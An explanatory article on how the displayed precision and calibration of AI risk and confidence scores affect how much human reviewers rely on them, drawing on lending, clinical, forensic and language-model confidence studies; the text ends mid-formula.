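# Numeric precision in AI risk scores and human over-reliance

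## What a displayed risk score is and when a reviewer relies on it too much

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely an outcome is and leave the decision to a person. The reviewer is the person who makes or confirms the decision, and the displayed score is the number they see on screen. For example, a loan officer might see that an applicant has a 73.28% chance of defaulting. A second version of the software runs the same model on the same applicant but rounds the result to 73%, and a third rounds it to 70%. What could the officer justifiably do differently with each version?

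Extra decimals in a risk score give a reviewer little reason to decide differently. If a bank refuses every applicant above 72%, an officer can go on with an application scored at 70% but has to turn down one scored at 73%. The difference between 73% and 73.28% matters only if the bank's cutoff falls between them or the officer must rank two applicants who both show 73%. The extra digits may still affect the officer's decision, since a figure with two decimals can look like the product of better measurement. Whether they do, and whether decisions get worse as a result, is an empirical question. Much of the evidence comes from studies of prices, advice and health risks, and studies of AI output are fairly recent.

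### Where reviewers meet scores

A risk score can largely determine whether someone gets a loan. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by placing them in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. It told the woman that its business partners made the actual decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low, and the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays such a decisive part. The case doesn't prove that any loan officer trusted a score too much, since the bank may simply have had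 a rule to refuse applicants with low scores.

Since 17 March 2026, SCHUFA has scored consumers from 100 to 999 points instead of in percentages, according to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score stuft viele Verbraucher deutlich schlechter ein*, an article on a German welfare-rights site. SCHUFA says the new score is clearer because consumers can add up the points for the twelve criteria themselves. The scale is still fine-grained, with 900 possible values, and lenders and consumers read it through rating classes. Small differences matter when they cross a class boundary, as when a fall from 710 to 705 points moves a person from "good" to "acceptable".

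American judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial may see much coarser scores. *How the PSA Works*, published by APPR, a US organisation that promotes better pretrial practice, explains that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, face a new arrest or face a new arrest for violence. The *PSA Scoring App*, which automates the calculation, produces scores of 1 to 6 for missed court dates and new arrests, but only a warning flag or no flag for violence. The PSA is an actuarial tool and need not involve AI in the current sense, but a judge who uses it is in much the same position as the loan officer.

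All of these are risk scores, which estimate the chance of an outcome. In diagnosis and content review, the displayed number is often a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the system's own answer is right. A moderator might read that a classifier is 91% confident that a post breaks the rules. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse, and the mistake can be serious. For example, a model that estimates a 30% chance that a scan shows cancer might answer "no cancer" with 70% confidence. A doctor who reads that 70% as the risk of cancer would think cancer more than twice as likely as the model estimated. Doctors do seem to respond to confidence scores. In breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low confidence scores reduced participants' trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer to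 reach a diagnosis.

A language model, which generates text in answer to questions, may produce a confidence score simply because it was asked for one. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers asked a model for a whole number between 0 and 100 according to how likely its answer was to be correct, and explained that 70 meant "moderately confident". That explanation doesn't tie 70 to any particular frequency of right answers. The main finding, stated in the title, is a reason not to read "70%" beside such an answer to mean that seven in ten are right. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) gives designers sensible advice: "Know what your confidence values mean before you decide how to present them."

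### Precision, accuracy, calibration and stated uncertainty

Numeric precision is how finely a display states a number. For example, 73.28% is more precise than 73%, which is more precise than 70%. A programmer can add two decimals to any score by changing a line of code, without improving the model that produces it.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. For yes-or-no answers, it is the share that are correct. The accuracy of a single probability is harder to judge, because the applicant either defaults or repays. A 73% risk of default is not wrong just because the applicant repaid, since about 27 out of 100 applicants with that score should repay.

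People who assess probabilities therefore look at calibration, the agreement between stated chances and observed frequencies. In a well calibrated lending system, about 70% of the applicants scored 70% default. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If one applicant in five defaults and the system scores everyone 20%, it is perfectly calibrated but does not help the loan officer decide whom to refuse.

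Stated uncertainty is additional information about how far off the score itself might be, for example "73%, probably between 60% and 84%". A 73% shown alone indicates uncertainty about the applicant, but not how accurate the score is. Readers can easily take decimal places as a sign of accuracy, as if 73.28% meant "certainly not 74%". If the evidence doesn't support that much precision, the display has false precision.

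A small invented example keeps precision and calibration apart. Two lenders each look back at 200 past applicants who all received the same score.

| | Displayed score | Defaults among 200 | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 73.28% | 110 | 55% | 18.28 points |
| System B | 70% | 141 | 70.5% | 0.5 points |

System A's score is more precise than System B's but worse calibrated. It implied about 147 defaults in 200 cases, which was 18 points too high. Sampling error for that many cases is typically about three points, so it does not explain the gap. Rounding the score to 70% would still leave it 15 points too high. Displaying System B's score as 70.00% would give the officer no additional information.

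### When following a score is a mistake

Anchoring is the shift of an estimate towards a number seen beforehand. It can make a reviewer's estimate more or less accurate. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants shifted their estimates towards the AI's suggestion whether adopting it would have improved or worsened their independent assessment.

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. Under-reliance means setting the AI aside when it is right and following it would have been better. Both are behaviours, so *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance from trust, which is an attitude. People may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a reviewer with a long queue can follow a score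 without trusting it much.

Researchers disagree on which cases to count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they had given the same answer before seeing the AI's. Another ten looked only at cases where the person and the AI had disagreed at first, and the remaining two asked whether the AI's influence on the decision was beneficial or harmful. Counting only disagreements seems better for studying how a score affects a reviewer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first decision already matched the advice. For a yes-or-no decision, a case that starts with a disagreement has four possible results.

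| Reviewer's first decision | AI's advice | What the reviewer does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Stays | Under-reliance |

Simply adding up these results can mislead. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) noted an apparent contradiction in published work. People working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting its wrong recommendations, which is usually defined as relying on it too much.

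Over-reliance can cause more of a reviewer's mistakes than under-reliance, even when the reviewer would do better by following the AI every time. For example, a reviewer and an AI disagree in 100 cases. The AI is right in 70 of them, but the reviewer can't tell which 70. The reviewer follows the AI in 80 cases, chosen more or less at random. On average, the reviewer makes 24 mistakes by accepting bad advice and 14 by rejecting good advice. The reviewer therefore gets 62 cases right, compared with 70 by following the AI every time.

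Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They call it over-reliance only when this probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. In the example, the reviewer's probability is 0.80 and the rational decision-maker's is 1, so by their standard the reviewer under-relies. They also separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall from the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Their definition is useful for deciding how much a reviewer should defer to a system in general. The case-by-case definition is still needed to find where a score did harm, provided that one also counts the good advice that a reviewer who deferred less would have rejected.

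### How far a reviewer moves

Where reviewers give an estimate instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure the pull of a score directly. The reviewer writes down a first estimate, sees the score and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the reviewer has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

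Say the loan officer first puts the applicant's chance of default at 40%, then sees a score of 73% and settles on 60%. The officer has moved 20 points out of a possible 33:

(60 − 40) / (73 − 40) = 20/33 ≈ 0.61

A weight of 0 would mean that the officer ignored the score, and a weight of 1 that the officer adopted it outright.

The weight of 0.61 alone cannot show whether the officer relied too much on the score, because the effect of that reliance depends on how accurate the score was. If 45% of applicants like this one default, the officer's first estimate was 5 points off and the final one is 15 points off, so looking at the score made the estimate worse. If the true rate is 70%, the first estimate was 30 points off and the final one is 10 points off, so the same weight made the estimate better.

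Even an officer who cannot tell these situations apart often has good reason to move. When two estimates have independent errors, and neither runs systematically high or low, combining them cancels part of the error. The best weight to put on the score is then

best weight = r² / (r² + s²)

where r is the typical size of the reviewer's errors and s the typical size of the score's errors. If the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. If the reviewer's errors are typically twice as large, it is 0.8. A weight of 0.61 suits an officer whose errors run about a quarter larger than the system's, and for that officer, sticking to 40% for fear of anchoring would be the mistake. The formula is only a guide, because an officer and a model who work from the same application form will tend to share some errors.

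Two properties of the weight of advice can distort research on digits. First, when the initial estimate is close to the score, small movements produce large values. If an officer starts at 70% and the score is 73%, moving one point gives a weight of a third. Second, rounding the score changes the advice, which changes the weight. An officer who goes from 40% to 60% has a weight of 0.67 if the screen showed 70%, 0.61 if it showed 73% and 0.60 if it showed 73.28%. The round score appears most influential even though the officer's estimate moved by the same amount each time. Researchers can guard against this by using round scores that lie above the precise ones as well as below them.

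The evidence needs to show whether more digits lead reviewers to give a score more weight, and whether this happens when the score is wrong. Showing that scores influence people is not enough. For example, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that participants switched to the AI's prediction more often when they could see its confidence score, but it compared showing a score with showing none, not scores with different numbers of digits.

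A larger weight would not be harmful by itself, because reviewers who had been giving too little weight to a good system would benefit from relying on it more, whatever the reason. But software prints the same number of decimals on accurate and inaccurate scores, so the digits don't help reviewers tell them apart. To find out whether the digits do harm, researchers need to collect reviewers' first estimates, assign displays at random and include cases where the score is known to be wrong. The choice of participants also matters. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and in about half of the 22, the researchers acknowledged the limits of using lay people on tasks outside their expertise. A loan officer who handles such files every day and has to answer for the bad loans may treat the second decimal differently.

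## How many digits a score can support

A model can print any number of decimals because it gets its scores from a formula. Logistic regression, a common method for estimating risk, multiplies each fact about a loan applicant by a weight and adds up the results to get a total, z. It then converts the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 1.00887, the probability is 0.732799 to six places, and the computer stores about ten more. The loan officer's screen shows 73.28%. The weights are estimated from data on past applicants, but the formula returns as many digits with 50 applicants as with 5 million.

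The digits in a risk score can mean very little when the model was fitted to a small sample. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation in which the researchers knew each person's true risk and fitted the same kind of model to random samples of 50 to 5,000 people. Across the small samples, the estimates for a single person could range over the whole scale from 0 to 1.

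### How many past cases each digit needs

Suppose the bank finds 400 past applicants who match the new one in everything the model takes into account, and 292 of them (73%) defaulted. The standard error, which is the typical gap between the rate in a sample of this size and the true rate, is

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 400) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 69% to 77%, so 400 matching cases leave even the second digit open.

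A display of 73% suggests that the true figure lies between 72.5% and 73.5%, a margin of half a point. The number of cases needed for a margin m, at the same 95% level, is

cases = 1.96² × 0.73 × 0.27 / m²

| Displayed score | Margin it suggests | Matching cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (steps of ten) | 5 points | about 300 |
| 73% | 0.5 points | about 30,000 |
| 73.3% | 0.05 points | about 3 million |
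| 73.28% | 0.005 points | about 300 million |

Each further digit takes a hundred times as many cases. This arithmetic accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the past applicants are a random sample of the population the new applicant comes from, and that the bank recorded everything about them correctly.

Few banks have even 400 exact matches, so a model has to combine data from applicants who are alike in some ways and different in others. Statisticians can still estimate the sampling error of the result. Riley and colleagues give the example of CRASH, an online tool for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it shows a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval is generally wider for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics, since the data contain fewer people like them.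 A similar tool, IMPACT, displays no interval, so its users can't see how uncertain a particular score is.

Finite data also limit any check of calibration. Suppose a lender has 10,000 past loans, with scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If it checks scores to two decimals, it has about one loan per score, which is too few to check calibration. With whole percentages, it has about 100 loans per score, and the standard error at 73% is 4.4 points. With steps of ten, it has about 1,000 loans per step, and the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The lender can therefore establish that its scores in the seventies are about right as a group, but it can't confirm that 73.28% is more accurate than 73.31%.

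### One person, several scores

More data reduce sampling error, but the choice of model can still change one person's score a lot. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, used the records of 3,855,660 patients in England. Doctors there used a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and guidelines set the threshold for prescribing a statin at 10%. The researchers built a model with the same variables as QRISK2, then added more variables in stages. The table shows how the scores changed for women whom the first model scored at 9% to 10%.

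| Model | Change from the model before | Scores of the middle 95% of these women |
|---|---|---|
| A | Same variables as QRISK2 | 9–10% (by selection) |
| B | Adds the new variables of QRISK3 | 8.0–13.5% |
| C | Adds others, such as alcohol abuse and anxiety | 7.7–16.1% |
| D | Adds the calendar year | 4.9–15.0% |
| E | Adds the region | 4.6–15.5% |
| F | Fills gaps in records with modelled values instead of averages | 4.4–16.3% |

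Model A's 95% confidence interval for these women ran, on average, from 9.1% to 9.9%. Anyone who saw only that interval would think the score was accurate to within half a percentage point. Yet the models performed almost equally on the standard measure, Harrell's C, which estimates how often the higher-scored of two patients falls ill sooner. It was 0.86 for model A and 0.87 for the others.

Models with the same Harrell's C are "equally good" only at putting patients in the right order. They can still differ in calibration, and adding the calendar year corrected a fault in model A. Even two perfectly calibrated models can give a woman different scores, because each compares her with a different group. For example, 9.5% of women who share her age, blood pressure and smoking habits may fall ill, compared with 13% of those who also share her history of anxiety and live in her region. Both figures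 are correct, and there may be no single "true" risk that more decimal places could express more accurately.

Differences between methods can be just as large. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared predictions of cardiovascular risk for 3.6 million patients. According to Health Exec's *Machine learning models about as trustworthy as conventional means for risk prediction*, all 19 models predicted disease in the population well enough. But patients with a predicted risk of 9.5% to 10.5% on a conventional calculator had predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% in a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 2.4% to 7.2% in a neural network.

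Both of those ranges lie entirely below 9.5%, which suggests a shared bias. The University of Manchester's *Revolutionary algorithms underestimate risk to patients* gives a likely reason: many machine learning methods can't account for patients who move away before the ten years are up. If a model counts those patients as having stayed healthy, its scores are too low. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from a known error that a careful developer could avoid.

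Forensic tools also give conflicting ratings. *Different Actuarial Risk Measures Produce Different Risk Rankings for Sexual Offenders* (Barbaree, Langton and Peacock, 2006) compared five tools for estimating whether a sex offender will reoffend. Only 20 of 262 men (less than 8%) were rated high risk by all five tools or low risk by all five, according to *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011). That count leaves out any men whom all five placed in the middle, so it somewhat overstates the disagreement.

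The problem remains even when tools share a set of categories. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* examined two tools that sort men into the same five risk levels and found that they disagreed on the level for about two thirds of the sample. With this much disagreement, the decimals in a score seem to matter little, since a second tool might have changed the category.

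### Scores that go out of date

A score can also become less accurate as the world changes after its developers collect their data. Pate and colleagues found that the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% with each calendar year, after allowing for the other variables. At that pace, if a patient's risk is 10% in one calendar year, an otherwise identical patient would have a risk of about 8.2% five years later and 6.8% after ten. A calculator that ignores the trend would show 10% for all three patients, however many decimal places it displays.

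The researchers estimated that model A put about 6.7 million people in England above the threshold for statin treatment in 2016, and that model F would move about 3.8 million of them below it, mostly because of the trend.

Something similar happened with Static-99, a tool widely used to assess sex offenders. *Alice In Actuarial-Land* reports that researchers with larger datasets found the same score corresponded to significantly different reoffending rates in different samples. Evaluators had relied on the original percentages for almost a decade, then received several new sets, with changing instructions on which to use.

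### What rounding costs

Rounding doesn't make a score more accurate. If 73% is the bank's best estimate, 70% is usually slightly worse, even when the interval around both is wide. The Brier score, a common measure of error for probabilities, shows how much worse. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many cases. Lower is better.

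Suppose an applicant's calibrated score is p and the screen shows q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from uncertainty about whether this applicant will default, so it stays the same whatever the screen shows. The second is the amount that rounding adds. Showing 73% as 70% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to an expected score of about 0.197. Showing 73.28% as 73% adds less than 0.00001.

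If the scores are spread evenly within rounding steps of width w, the rounding error is equally likely to be anything from −w/2 to w/2. The average of its square is

w² / 12

For steps of ten points, w is 0.1 and the average loss from rounding is about 0.0008, while for whole percentages the loss is about 0.000008. The standard error of 2.2 points in the bank's 400 cases corresponds to a loss of about 0.0005 on the same scale, some sixty times the loss from dropping the decimals. A bank with data like that loses practically nothing by showing whole percentages, but with steps of ten it would lose a little more than it does from sampling error.

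Rounding that barely changes a model's average accuracy can still change many decisions near a threshold. In Pate and colleagues' test group of 200,000 women, model A put 30,509 above the 10% threshold for a statin. If a clinic rounded every score to the nearest ten before applying the threshold, everyone between 5% and 15% would count as 10%, and another 18,762 women, more than 9% of the group, would qualify. Rounding would move each of their scores by at most five points, so it could add no more than 0.0025 to their expected Brier score.

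The change hardly matters for a woman at 9.6%, because the benefits and drawbacks of treatment should be about equal at the threshold, but the case for treatment is much weaker for a woman at 5%. The clinic can avoid the problem by comparing the unrounded score with the threshold and rounding only what it displays. Further calculations should also use the unrounded score. A lender that rounds a 0.4% risk to 0% and then multiplies by 1,000 loans will expect no defaults instead of four.

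Unrounded scores don't make close decisions reliable, though. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The usual formula puts his risk at 5.1%, which favours the biopsy. Averaging over the uncertainty in the model's weights gives 4.7%, which favours going without. A whole-number display would show both as 5%. His decision therefore depends on the first decimal, which depends on the calculation the statistician chose.

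### How finely skilled forecasters can judge

The strongest evidence that fine distinctions can be worth keeping comes from people who forecast world events. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers divided the percentage scale into equal steps, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its step and calculated how much the Brier score rose.

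| Forecasters | Seven steps: mean rise (median) | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

For the whole group, the loss from seven steps is close to what w²/12 predicts. Steps of one seventh should add about 0.0017 to the Brier score, which is 1.1% of the group's average of 0.153. The superforecasters' percentage loss was far larger, partly because their scores were so low that a small addition was a large share of them.

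The effect of rounding also depends on where a forecast falls on the scale. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to seven steps raised the Brier score by an average of 85.8% in the lowest and highest steps, compared with 1.8% in the middle step. If a forecaster says 99% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.0001. Rounding that forecast to about 93%, the midpoint of the top step, raises the error to 0.005, about fifty times as large. An AI score that is reliable near 0% or 100% could lose information in the same way, so the case for finer steps is stronger at the ends of the scale than around 50%.

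But the study does not support decimals. The researchers looked for the smallest number of steps at which a person's typical loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which means steps of about nine points. This is a cautious estimate, and people who made more forecasts tended to get higher numbers, perhaps only because more data make small losses easier to detect. About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five, so the forecasters seldom tried to be more exact than that. They were also judging political events, on average 76 days ahead, and a model with millions of loan records may well be able to make finer distinctions.

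### The numbers language models give for their own confidence

When a language model states its confidence as a number, it generates that number as text, much as it generates the rest of its answer. The 0–100 scale used in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* allows 101 different scores, but Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use very few of them. They asked six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and requested a whole-number confidence score with each answer. Each model used 15 to 28 different scores, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its replies.

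Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it used for 42% of its answers, and 85% of those were right. The two Llama 4 models most often gave 90. Between 89% and 97% of all scores were multiples of five, and round numbers were even more common than among the human forecasters.

Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence on scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100, and measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, given each model's accuracy on the task. On this measure, 1 is ideal and 0 means that the ratings carry no information. The 0–20 scale gave better results than 0–100 for all six models and for a seventh that the researchers added as a check. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The 0–5 scale did worse than 0–20 for every model.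 Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five points on the 0–100 scale, so switching to 0–20 mostly removes values that the models rarely used.

The preference for round numbers persisted on scales where it made little sense. When the researchers asked for a number between 0 and 73, about 77% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five, though only a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% were multiples of five, and nearly 9% of its replies fell well outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang attribute the preference for round numbers to how often particular numbers appear in the text the models learned from. Their analysis of two models' internal probabilities fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

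Because so many scores are identical, the measured calibration depends on how the researcher groups them. For the same GPT-5.2 answers and scores on the general knowledge questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.2 points with ten groups covering equal score ranges and 5.1 points with ten groups containing equal numbers of answers.

These results come from question-and-answer tests with known solutions, and may not carry over to open-ended work such as summarising a case file. For developers who use such scores, the 0–20 scale looks like a modest improvement, but how the software displays the score also matters. If it converts 19 out of 20 into "95%", a reviewer cannot tell that the model could not have answered 94% or 96%.

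## How AI scores move reviewers' judgements, whatever their precision

A loan officer may follow a score of 73.28% because the decimals are impressive, because the score is high, because there is no time to check the file, or because earlier scores turned out to be right. All but the first of these reasons apply equally to a score of 73%. To measure what the decimals add, researchers first need to know how strongly scores influence people regardless of precision.

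### How far pathologists moved towards an AI's estimate

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. The figure matters because a genetic test needs enough tumour DNA to work. For direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25%, and if a pathologist passes a sample below it, the test may wrongly come back negative.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology professionals, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated this percentage for 20 images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They first worked without AI, and two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

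With the AI, the participants' mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with the limit.

The researchers measured anchoring separately from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. They counted a case of automation bias when a participant working alone had put the sample on the correct side of the 25% threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, a participant who had been on the wrong side switched to agree with an AI that was right. Switches to the AI's side were therefore slightly more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though the average error fell.

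The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, but this kind of error can only occur when the AI is wrong and the participant was right before. The rate at which participants gave in to a wrong AI in those cases must be higher.

For anchoring, the threshold didn't matter. The researchers looked at how far each estimate had moved, using a variant of the weight of advice:

relative shift = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

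The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the mean was 0.51. A weakness of the formula is that it ignores direction. If a pathologist starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and moves away from it to 30%, the relative shift is 10/40, or 0.25, as if the pathologist had moved towards the AI's estimate. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5.

A second analysis avoided this problem by modelling the final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's first estimate (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). If two participants started from the same estimate but one saw an AI figure 10 points higher than the other did, that participant's final estimate would typically be 4.4 points higher. This is a fairly strong effect compared with earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*, in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. But *Stuck on Suggestions*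 also cites a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an algorithm gave it a mean weight of about 0.54.

The 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group did the second round without the AI. People who judge the same image twice rarely give the same answer. When their first estimate was poor, a second look would often bring them closer to the truth, and so closer to any accurate AI estimate. Some of the 38 overturned judgements may also be due to ordinary inconsistency.

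The same problem affects the most encouraging result. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants may have recognised some of the bad advice, but the researchers had sorted the cases by who was closer to the truth, so simply reconsidering a case would produce part of this difference even if participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. The weight of 0.30 still suggests that they couldn't completely ignore advice that was worse than their own judgement.

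Time pressure increased the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of overturned judgements was 19 both with and without the time limit. The mean error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 points, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The researchers divided all participants into four bands, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and the relative shift fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. The shift would therefore be about 0.18 lower in the most experienced band than in the least experienced, although the latter had only two participants. Participants who felt more confident when using the AI relied on it more, but their confidence may have come from agreeing with it.

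The screen also showed the cells that the AI had detected and example images to explain its reasoning. Either could have made the estimate more persuasive, so the number may not account for the whole effect.

### What happens when confidence scores are too high or too low

Researchers can change a confidence score without changing the AI's answer, which makes it easier to isolate the score's effect.

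In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people which of three cities a photo showed. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score, and then made a final choice. The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of 42 and varied only how confident the AI appeared. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group.

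| AI's average confidence | AI's accuracy | Advice adopted | Gain in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 70% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Participants in all three groups improved with the AI's help, but those with the well-calibrated AI improved most. Overconfidence raised the misuse rate, the researchers' measure of following wrong advice, from 28% to 41%. Underconfidence raised the disuse rate, their measure of rejecting correct advice, from 73% to 83%.

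Few participants noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. When asked whether the AI had been underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most participants thought the scores were appropriate. The groups also reported similar levels of trust in the AI, although one adopted its advice far more often than another. Asking reviewers how much they trust a score is therefore a poor way to measure its influence on them.

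In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference without showing participants any numbers. They gave 184 members of the public 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. The AI was right on half the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the researchers classed the AI's confidence as calibrated, but by only 2 points when they classed it as miscalibrated.

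This result is harder to interpret than it first appears. The researchers called the AI calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. But a perfectly calibrated system should be wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and this scheme would count each of those errors as miscalibration. Participants also saw the same puzzles with the same advice, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

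The experiment clearly shows that people followed the confidence label. To measure automation bias, Fregosi and colleagues compared how often participants abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The result was 0.46 when the AI expressed high confidence and 0.14 when it expressed low confidence, where a higher value means more bias. "Miscalibrated" and "calibrated" advice have the same two values, respectively, because wrong advice with high confidence is miscalibrated by definition.

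Low confidence caused the opposite mistake, leading people to reject correct advice. On a similar measure, where values above 1 mean that people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it, the result was 5.96 for low confidence and 0.53 for high. When an AI is better at the task than they are, people can do much worse by giving too much weight to its low confidence.

Health professionals respond to confidence scores too. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 radiologists, oncologists and other professionals in breast cancer care classified ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. High scores increased their trust but also led to over-reliance, which made their diagnoses less accurate. The lay participants reacted similarly, though this study's sample was small and everyone saw the versions of the display in a set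 order.

Showing an AI's confidence can lead to less accurate decisions than hiding it if the AI is poor enough. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 online workers identify blurred images with help from one of three AI classifiers. About half saw the AI's confidence in each possible answer as a shade of green, and the others saw only its top answer. The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, but lowered them by 23% with the worst. Participants with the worst classifier were also more likely to change their answer when they could see its confidence.

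The researchers suspect that poor calibration was the cause, since the least accurate classifier also had the least reliable confidence scores. They could not test this because the classifiers also differed in accuracy. The confidence display often highlighted several possible answers, so participants saw extra suggestions as well as a measure of certainty.

### Learning to correct a misleading score

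If a system always shows 80% when the correct figure is 70%, a reviewer could in principle learn to subtract ten points. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. Their 200 online participants each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched moving dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately whether their judgement was correct, and earned a cent if it was.

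The numbers of dots were equal, so the confidence score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

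Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, but by the last ten trials they accepted 19%, almost the same as in the standard group. People had more trouble when the scores were reversed: 44% of that group never did much better than guessing, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model in which people translate the displayed confidence, c, into their own belief, v, that the AI is right:

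log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

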